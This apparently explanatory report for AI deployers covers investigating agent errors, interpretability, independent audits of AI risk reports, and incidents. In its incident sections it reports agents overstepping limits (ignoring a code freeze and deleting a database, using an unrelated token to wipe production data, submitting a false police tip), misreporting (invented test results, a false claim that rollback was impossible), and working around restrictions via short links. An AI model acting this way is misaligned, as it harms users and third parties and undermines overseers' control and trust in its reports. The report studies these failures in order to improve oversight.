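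In one case, Google's open model Gemma 3 27B was given a short function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function could return numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names caused this error. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it in only one of 30 attempts.

In another case, a model helped an employee covertly get around safety review and legal oversight. The investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Deployers often write such instructions, and few would see one as a risk to legal compliance.

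The retailer could rerun the coffee-machine case 30 times with the sentence about the manager and 30 times without it. If the agent pays in 26 of the runs with the sentence and in only one of the runs without it, the sentence clearly affects the decision. The retailer should also try replacing the sentence with a harmless one of similar length, since deleting it also changes the message's length and tone. Like any replay, this requires a copy of the retailer's systems and a complete log of the original run.

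A complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 with a leading model, and Karvonen and colleagues found that a cheaper model could investigate successfully for less than a tenth of that. Investigating five wrong refunds a day would cost at most $10.

The method works poorly for rare mistakes. If the agent makes a mistake in only one of 200 runs on the same input, there is an 86% chance that 30 reruns won't show it. The retailer would need about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and far more to compare two versions of the message.

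### What interpretability can offer a deployer

Interpretability researchers look for explanations inside a model, often in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read activations. One answers questions about them, one describes them in ordinary language, and one breaks them down into labelled features.

Researchers gave an AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, a record of what a model had done and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. In some cases the predictor had only the record, and in others it could also use one of the tools being tested up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when the researchers used predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when they had an AI spend a night trying to improve how the predictor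 used the tools.

The tools' output usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the tool that uses ordinary language explicitly stated a causal connection for only 0.6%. For the refund, such a tool might report that the model was representing both "manager" and "refund", which anyone could guess from reading the customer's message.

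The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and asked an AI to find it. That training tends to leave traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt. The tools may therefore be more useful for checking whether someone has tampered with a model than for explaining an ordinary mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues note that their test covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a prompt. Developers most want interpretability for questions that such edits can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The researchers also excluded methods that alter a model's internal activity, because using them would be close to running the experiment itself. Their result is discouraging for the harder questions too, but it doesn't rule out better tools.

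Most deployers rent their models, so they can't use these tools themselves, but they can ask the developer what it found with them before releasing the model. Developers have begun to publish such findings, usually with warnings about how far to trust them.

### Asking the agent

An agent may be no better than another model at explaining its own decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. A model with private knowledge of its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can after the same training, but neither model did. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether models have such knowledge, and this result may not hold for larger models.

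When a model was trained to write explanations, they helped weaker AI readers predict its behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The retailer should treat its agent's explanation for paying $90 much as it would treat another model's guess based on the same log.

### How much explanation a deployer needs

Some people think organisations should not let an agent act in high-stakes cases unless the agent can explain itself. Bartoletti and Dawson want agents to have "legible reasoning paths", so that people can see how and why an agent reached its output and challenge it. They argue that trust turns into dependency when users can't tell why an agent responds as it does.

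The best argument for requiring explanations is that tests can't cover every situation. An agent may pass every test for a bad reason. For example, it may refuse late returns only when the customer writes politely, and pass because all the late returns in the tests came from polite customers. It would fail once a rude customer asked for a late return, but an explanation might reveal the problem before then.

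Others would put performance ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. A retailer can use an error rate of 0.5% to help estimate its losses, whereas a persuasive explanation may only raise its trust in the agent. This argument is weaker when the tests don't resemble the real work, as VentureBeat's respondents found when agents passed internal tests and then failed in front of customers.

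A third view, which fits the evidence best, is that an explanation is useful only if someone can check it against the record. Hint tests show that written reasoning can omit what mattered, and the experiments with people show that a reasonable-looking account can make them accept mistakes. That view is slightly too strong, because even an unchecked explanation can help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent's reasoning mentions a manager's promise, the retailer knows which sentence to remove first.

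The retailer should base any decision to widen the agent's boundary on measured errors, not on how sensible its explanations sound. It can use the explanations to find out which errors to test for. If reruns confirm that the false promise caused the $90 refund, the retailer can have the refund tool check the delivery date itself and reject late requests, whatever the customer claims or the agent gives as its reason.

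## Audits by independent reviewers

When a retailer expands what its agent is allowed to do, it usually relies on figures from the team that runs the agent. That team chose the tests and probably wants the project to continue. In an independent audit, someone outside the team assesses the agent, such as the company's internal audit department, a firm it hires or a regulator.

### Scope and criteria

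The reviewer and the retailer first agree on the audit's scope, which is the system, versions and period it covers. "Refund payments by release 3.2 in October and November 2026" is a clear scope, but it leaves out the emails, which are harder to correct than the refunds.

The scope of an audit should also specify how far its result applies to later versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low and would also be very low for future models within stated limits. For example, a retailer could treat an audit of its refund agent as expired once the vendor replaces the underlying model.

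One audit rarely covers everyone whose work affects the agent. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects share responsibility for managing an agent's risks, and that none can make the agent reliable alone. For example, an audit of the model's developer won't reveal a mistake in the returns policy of a retailer that uses the agent.

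The reviewer also needs criteria to judge the agent against. A reviewer can test whether fewer than 1.1% of the refund agent's refunds break the returns policy, but can't test a general claim that the agent is safe. At roughly that 1.1% rate, the retailer would break even with recovery in place.

Criteria are much harder to write for the most serious risks. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra says outside investigators should work more like scientists for now, forming hypotheses about the risks and finding ways to test them.

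### Access and sampling

An auditor of the refund agent needs its log, the policy and software versions in force at the time, and a test copy of the agent. The auditor should choose which refunds to examine and draw them from the payment company's statement, because a sample from the log would miss any refund the agent failed to record.

The sample has to be large enough to test the criterion. If the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong, a reviewer who checks 200 has a 37% chance of finding no errors. That result would show only that the true rate is probably below 1.5%, which isn't enough to show that it meets a 1.1% limit. Five errors in 1,000 refunds would put the rate below about 1.05% with 95% confidence. At two minutes per refund, checking 1,000 would take about 33 hours. Only about 100 of them would be disputes over damaged goods, so the retailer might pay for a separate sample of those.

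Collecting evidence for an auditor can itself reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. In August, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts to share with METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It might not have noticed the missed set if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for an outside reviewer.

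Access alone isn't enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

### Whether a safeguard exists and whether it works

A reviewer can often confirm that a safeguard exists by reading documents and settings. Finding out whether it works takes a test.

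| Safeguard | Evidence that it exists | Test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| $100 limit on refunds | A setting in the refund tool | Request $101, then two payments of $75 for one order |
| Approval of emails about disputes | A written rule and a list of approvers | Put wrong emails in the queue and count how many staff stop |
| Complete log | Entries for every working day | Compare the log with the payment company's statement |
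| One-hour hold on refunds | A "cancel" button | Cancel 20 test refunds and check that no money arrives |

Accountants make a similar distinction when they report on a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

A working safeguard may not cover every route to the system. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. A reviewer who tested the classifiers only through the public product could have found no fault with them. The retailer's auditor should therefore ask for a list of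 every way to reach the refund tool, including those that only staff and suppliers use.

An agent is also harder to test if it can tell it is being tested, because it may then behave better than usual. Bengio and colleagues list tests that still work in this situation as a research priority. In the meantime, an auditor can make test complaints look real and compare how the agent handles them with how it handles a sample of real cases.

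### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. To meet it, an organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide how to treat those risks, monitor the results, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

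An outside certification body first examines the organisation's documents. Its auditors then visit, interview staff and inspect records to check that staff follow what the documents say. Certificates typically last three years, with a smaller check each year. Certification is good evidence that someone in the organisation is responsible for AI risk and that a process exists for dealing with mistakes.

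But the certificate applies to the management system, not to any particular agent. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and auditors don't have to test the refund agent on difficult complaints. The organisation also chooses the scope and can leave out listed controls if it justifies the omission. In principle, a retailer could be certified while its agent got 20% of disputes wrong, if the retailer had assessed the risk, recorded its decision to accept it and kept monitoring the results.

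A retailer choosing between two vendors could reasonably prefer the certified one. It should still check whether the certificate covers the product it is buying and ask for test results from the version it will use.

### Findings and follow-up

A good audit considers whether a claim is true separately from whether the evidence supports it. METR (2026) did this in its May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6.

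METR found that the survey had too few respondents, questions that were too coarse and a framing that could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

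The review recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that might give earlier warning. METR then wrote a second version that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes, and published both versions with a list of the differences, so readers can see which criticisms the company responded to. A retailer's auditor could do the same by giving each finding an owner and a deadline, then repeating the failed tests to check that the fixes work. Just asking the team whether it has fixed a problem would only check that a fix exists.

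### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds this rating from eight claims. They include the following:

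- The models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

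Splitting a broad conclusion in this way helps a reviewer find its weak points. Anthropic lists some itself, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on that section in October. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged its argument and the evidence Anthropic had selected for it.

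METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Developers keep making models more capable, and each improvement weakens the main reason for METR's agreement.

Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection because a clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the review often misses faults. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the refund agent has a dangerous hidden fault. If a review finds such faults 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it finds them only half the time, the chance after a clean result is still about 5%.

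The internal report included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit those gaps. But anyone who read only the public report would have had too favourable a view of the monitoring, and METR could tell them so but could not show them the examples.

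Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a review harder to interpret. A reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid a veto, and the public can't know how many reviews a company has blocked.

### More access and more redactions

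Anthropic changed its terms that month, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that the company can still require redaction of some sensitive findings.

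METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence it couldn't discuss.

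The greater access led to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The public has to take much of this on trust. That matters more because, as METR acknowledges, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can judge the evaluators. If they publish only a verdict, a company can more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

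Some confidentiality seems unavoidable, but a deployer can more easily see an audit's full findings than the public can. A retailer that commissions an audit can give its board the full findings and its customers a summary. If it relies on a vendor's audit, it can ask to read the full version under a confidentiality agreement.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic accepts that evaluators need independence as well as expertise, and that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

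Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison between METR and a bank regulator. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will, which a bank can't do to its regulator. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and doubts that METR's staff would meet the independence standards that accountants must follow.

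METR's published criticisms are some evidence against this view, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to call a report "far from adequate". But METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in May, October and November. It may have been right each time, but the reviews alone don't show whether an evaluator more distant from Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion.

A field experiment with polluting factories provides better evidence on incentives. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat over two years. The state required such plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing a customer.

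The researchers left this system in place for about half the plants, chosen at random. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

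The trial is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits and that changing it can improve how the audited companies behave. Because the changes were tested together, we don't know how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements. The trial also depended on a regulator that could punish plants for a bad report. No instrument can check a model for hidden aims the way a technician can re-measure a chimney's emissions.

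Refunds are closer to chimneys in this respect. The retailer could have its board choose the auditor, agree the fee before any results are known and pay a second firm to recheck 40 of the refunds. If the team that runs the agent chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, the arrangement is the same as the old system in Gujarat.

### What is available and required now

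Deployers can't count on finding a published audit of the agent they want to buy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents. Developers had published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of them, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some developers probably ran tests that they didn't publish, which buyers can't assess, and disclosure may have improved since.

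In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, the largest AI developers pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most agents. It can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, and the developer can't end the evaluation. It can also demand access to the model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

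These commitments and powers apply to companies that develop models and don't require a retailer to have its refund agent audited. In Grant Thornton's 2026 *AI Impact Survey*, 78% of business leaders lacked strong confidence that their organisation could pass an independent audit of its AI governance within 90 days. Grant Thornton sells audit and advisory services, and respondents may have had very different audits in mind. A retailer can test its own readiness by asking a colleague from another department to pick 20 refunds from last month's payment statement and reconstruct each one from the log.

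## Deployments that went wrong

An audit can find a weak safeguard before it leads to harm. In three well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, people discovered the weakness only after an agent had deleted a company's data or sent a false tip to the police. Much of the evidence comes from the companies and customers involved, who had money or a reputation to protect.

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the investor who founded the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build a web app around a database of business contacts. According to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days and built everything on Replit, including the database.

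The agent could write code and run commands on the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to stop all changes to the live system. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. The agent deleted the database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

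Replit seems to have learned of the deletion from Lemkin, who posted screenshots on X on 18 July. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his reply with "We saw Jason's post."

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission (quoted in Tom's Hardware). "Panicked" explains little, because it doesn't identify an instruction or error message that someone could remove in a rerun to see whether the agent would still delete the data. The agent had also invented test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Its most harmful statement was probably its false claim that Lemkin couldn't roll the database back.

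The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes. Accounts differ on who used it to restore the data. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin did so himself, ignoring the agent's advice, while the article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Both say the data was recovered, so the lasting harm was probably modest. Masad offered Lemkin a refund.

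The freeze that failed seems to have existed only as an instruction to the agent, like a $100 refund limit that no software enforces. There was also no separate database for development. Masad announced one afterwards, together with improved rollback. With separate databases, the same commands would have deleted only test data, provided the agent could not reach the live one.

Better rollback would have made less difference, because a working rollback already existed and Lemkin seems at first to have believed the agent's claim that it didn't. Users need ordinary software to list the available checkpoints so that they don't have to rely on the agent that made the mistake. According to Replit's guide, a rollback also discards later edits and the conversation with the agent, so anyone who wants to investigate should copy that conversation first.

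### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS had the kind of separation that Replit lacked, but an AI agent still wiped its database and backups. The company makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of its systems. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, an infrastructure company.

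The founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he wrote about a day later. The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. To do this it needed an API token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. But Railway did not limit its tokens to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete live data. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. The agent sent one request, and Railway's software deleted the live database in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

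The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway's documentation, as Crane quotes it, stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Backups stored this way could never make a volume's deletion restorable in Waghmare and Sufi's sense.

Within 10 minutes, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had tests for it.

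#### What the agent wrote

When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. It then listed the rules it had broken, and Crane presents the list as a confession.

Crane's reading gives the rules too much credit. The most specific rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, which that rule didn't literally cover. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. The guess about staging is a plausible cause of the deletion, but nobody has published a rerun that tests it.

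The command Crane published is better evidence. It requests the deletion of a volume identified only by a string of letters and digits. Crane doesn't say whether the agent needed approval for such commands. If approval was required, a person reading that line might well have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, which is also what the agent assumed, according to its own output.

#### Recovery and cost

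The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect their cars, but the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS restored the old backup, but some newer customers were missing from the restored database while the payment system continued to bill them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out. He had contacted lawyers, but he gives no total for the financial losses.

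Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. That figure may come from Crane's complaint that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data more than 30 hours after the deletion. His customers were working again by then, with large gaps in their records, so the outage may have been shorter.

The three-month loss, which many articles repeat, was apparently not permanent either. The Verge reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Cooper helped restore it within an hour of joining the discussion on X. But ChatAI gives the wrong date for the deletion, and Crane's post implies a much longer wait, so the one-hour figure is doubtful.

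If Railway could restore the data, a copy must have survived where PocketOS couldn't reach it, and much of the weekend's damage came from not knowing that copy existed. Lemkin had the same problem at Replit. Delay can also make recovery harder. Once PocketOS had resumed work from the old backup, staff would have had to merge the recovered data with every booking made since.

#### Would Crane's remedies have worked?

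Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and asks for changes at both. The table shows how four of these changes would likely have affected the events of 24 April.

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Tokens limited by operation, environment and resource | The domain token could not have deleted a volume |
| Confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message | Crane would probably have refused, since nobody had asked for a deletion |
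| Backups stored outside the volume | The agent would still have deleted the database, but recent backups would have survived |
| Published recovery times | The agent would still have deleted everything, but PocketOS would have known whether to wait |

Limited tokens are the most dependable of these, because they don't rely on anyone paying attention. Confirmation would also suit this case better than routine commands, because companies rarely delete live storage and a text message about it would be unusual enough to read. But one of Crane's suggestions, making the user type the volume's name, would not have been enough, because an agent that can find a token can probably find the name too.

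Crane also wants limits built into the systems that agents connect to, so that an agent's written instructions are never the only protection. He cites an earlier case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. Crane says a Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent.

A delay might have worked as well as any of these changes. Crane complains that Railway had no cooling-off period for destructive operations. He raised the alarm within 10 minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion if Railway had held it for an hour.

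PocketOS could have prevented most of the loss without help from either supplier. It kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. Crane says he didn't know what the token could do, which is believable, but the warning about backups was in the documentation. Before buying storage from any provider, a deployer should check which protections in the table the service now has, and try to delete a test volume with a token that shouldn't allow it. The retailer could run the same test on every credential its refund agent can read.

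### Claude on real websites

Anthropic was both the developer and the deployer in the third case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
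- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check most of the cases.

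An AI agent submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open murder cases, and Claude filled in the tip form for one of the murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case."

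Replit's and PocketOS's agents made their doubtful statements after the damage, but in this case the false statement was itself the harmful action. Nobody could have found a problem by checking a log of what this agent did to its own files.

The police didn't notice the false tip until Anthropic called them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to investigators. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) suggests that the delay was a large part of the complaint.

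There was nothing to restore, and the direct consequences seem to have been some staff time and a meeting between police officials and Anthropic. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. The police account supports this for the tip, and the police had no reason to play the impact down. But Anthropic can't take much credit, since a spam filter it didn't run stopped the tip, presumably because it looked like the junk that public forms attract. A more detailed and convincing tip might have reached a detective, who would not have been told for 81 days that it was false.

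#### What was missing

Random selection put almost any public form on the internet within the agent's scope. There seems to have been no software-enforced rule that let the agent read real pages but not submit anything to them. The researchers could also have given it copies of pages, where submitted forms would reach no one. Telling an agent to stop before submitting a form is a weak safeguard if it can still submit the form. In a separate incident that Fortune describes, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before that step.

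The link-shortening cases differ because the software did contain a limit. A short link hides the address it leads to, so a tool that checks only the link the agent supplies can miss the page behind it.

After agents broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic tightened its controls before it told the police. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, announced a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

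Even if it had been running in July, it would probably have missed the tip, because Haiku 4.5's task was to use web pages, so it was expected to have internet access and didn't need to break out of anything. Anthropic had also searched transcripts of recent tests for similar escapes, but only those of models it hadn't yet released, and Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025. Both measures were sensible responses to the incidents that prompted them, but neither was designed to detect an agent filling in a form it shouldn't.

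#### What Anthropic changed in October

Anthropic said it was modifying Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that most of the behaviours are forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Training against persistence may well reduce the use of short links and borrowed tokens. PocketOS's agent arguably showed the same tendency when it met a credential problem and looked for another way in. The Philadelphia tip fits the description less well, because nothing in the published account suggests that the agent had met an obstacle. It carried out its task, which was to make up something to do on a page and do it. A limit in software would be a more dependable remedy for that than training. Many deployed agents need the live internet, but a deployer can list the sites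 where an agent may submit anything and give it read-only access to the rest.

### How many cases there might be

Three cases can't establish how often agents do serious harm, because they aren't a random sample. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience (ChatAI reports that Crane's post reached 4.5 million views), whereas a firm that quietly restores last night's backup doesn't make the news. Counting articles doesn't help either, since most of them rely on the same few posts. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) relies on Lemkin's account. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that repeats the report of a 30-hour outage but doesn't mention the recovery.

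Calculating a rate of harm requires counting the occasions when an agent could have done harm and didn't. Anthropic came closer to such a count when it searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and four of those contained a break-in, or about one in 2.3 million. But the transcripts came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, so the rate is weak evidence about agents at work in other companies. Anthropic also counted only incidents about as serious as the four it knew of. It considers the October cases much less serious, so the Philadelphia tip could have been among the transcripts without changing the count.

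The cases also cannot show how many failures safeguards prevented. Suppose agents try to delete live databases 1,000 times in a year, and tokens with limited permissions and approval gates stop 999 of the attempts. The public hears about one lost database, just as it would if there had been one attempt and no safeguards. Distinguishing these situations would require the deployers' own logs of refused calls and successful restores, which companies seldom publish.

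## Whether early safeguards reduce costly failures

Individual incidents can't show how many failures safeguards prevent. Even so, many companies that advise on AI or sell security for it are confident that organisations have fewer or less costly failures if they build audit, explanation and recovery before deploying agents widely than if they add them later. Supporting this claim requires evidence that safeguards work and that timing matters. For example, a retailer could believe that an undo function reduces losses and still launch its refund agent in March and add the function in June.

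### Who makes the claim

The consultancy Deloitte warns against skipping guardrails to speed up adoption, because retrofitting oversight is "likely a slower, costlier route". In its own survey of 3,235 leaders, only 21% said their organisations had a mature governance model for agents. This suggests that many companies might want guidance on governance, but it doesn't show what retrofitting would cost them.

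In *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), the standards company BSI urges organisations to design accountability in from the start. It recommends ISO/IEC 42001, for which it sells training, but concedes there is little evidence that any one governance model is best at preventing failures. IBM, which sells identity, encryption and automated security products, goes further in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), saying that ungoverned AI systems are more likely to suffer a breach and that their breaches cost more.

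These companies see many badly protected systems, so they may well be right. But they have little reason to publish a finding that safeguards make no difference.

### Gartner's forecast

People often cite a forecast by the research company Gartner in support of early safeguards. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. A year earlier, Gartner (2024) had predicted that by the end of 2025 companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after a first trial, for the same three reasons or because of poor data quality.

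The 2025 forecast still has a year to run. The closest available figure comes from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that companies had indefinitely paused or discontinued 30% of their agent pilots. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases, or about 15% of all pilots. The forecast therefore looks plausible, though a company can restart a paused pilot, and a pilot is not a full project.

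Even if Gartner's forecast proves right, it will provide little evidence about safeguards, because Gartner doesn't divide the cancellations among its three causes. A cancellation can also prevent a costly failure, as it would if the retailer found in testing that its agent mishandles disputes and dropped the project.

### Surveys of losses and incidents

EY (2025), which sells assurance and consulting, surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. Almost all (99%) reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. EY puts the average loss at $4.4 million. These losses may not have involved agents, since the most common risks were breaches of AI regulations, harm to sustainability goals and biased outputs.

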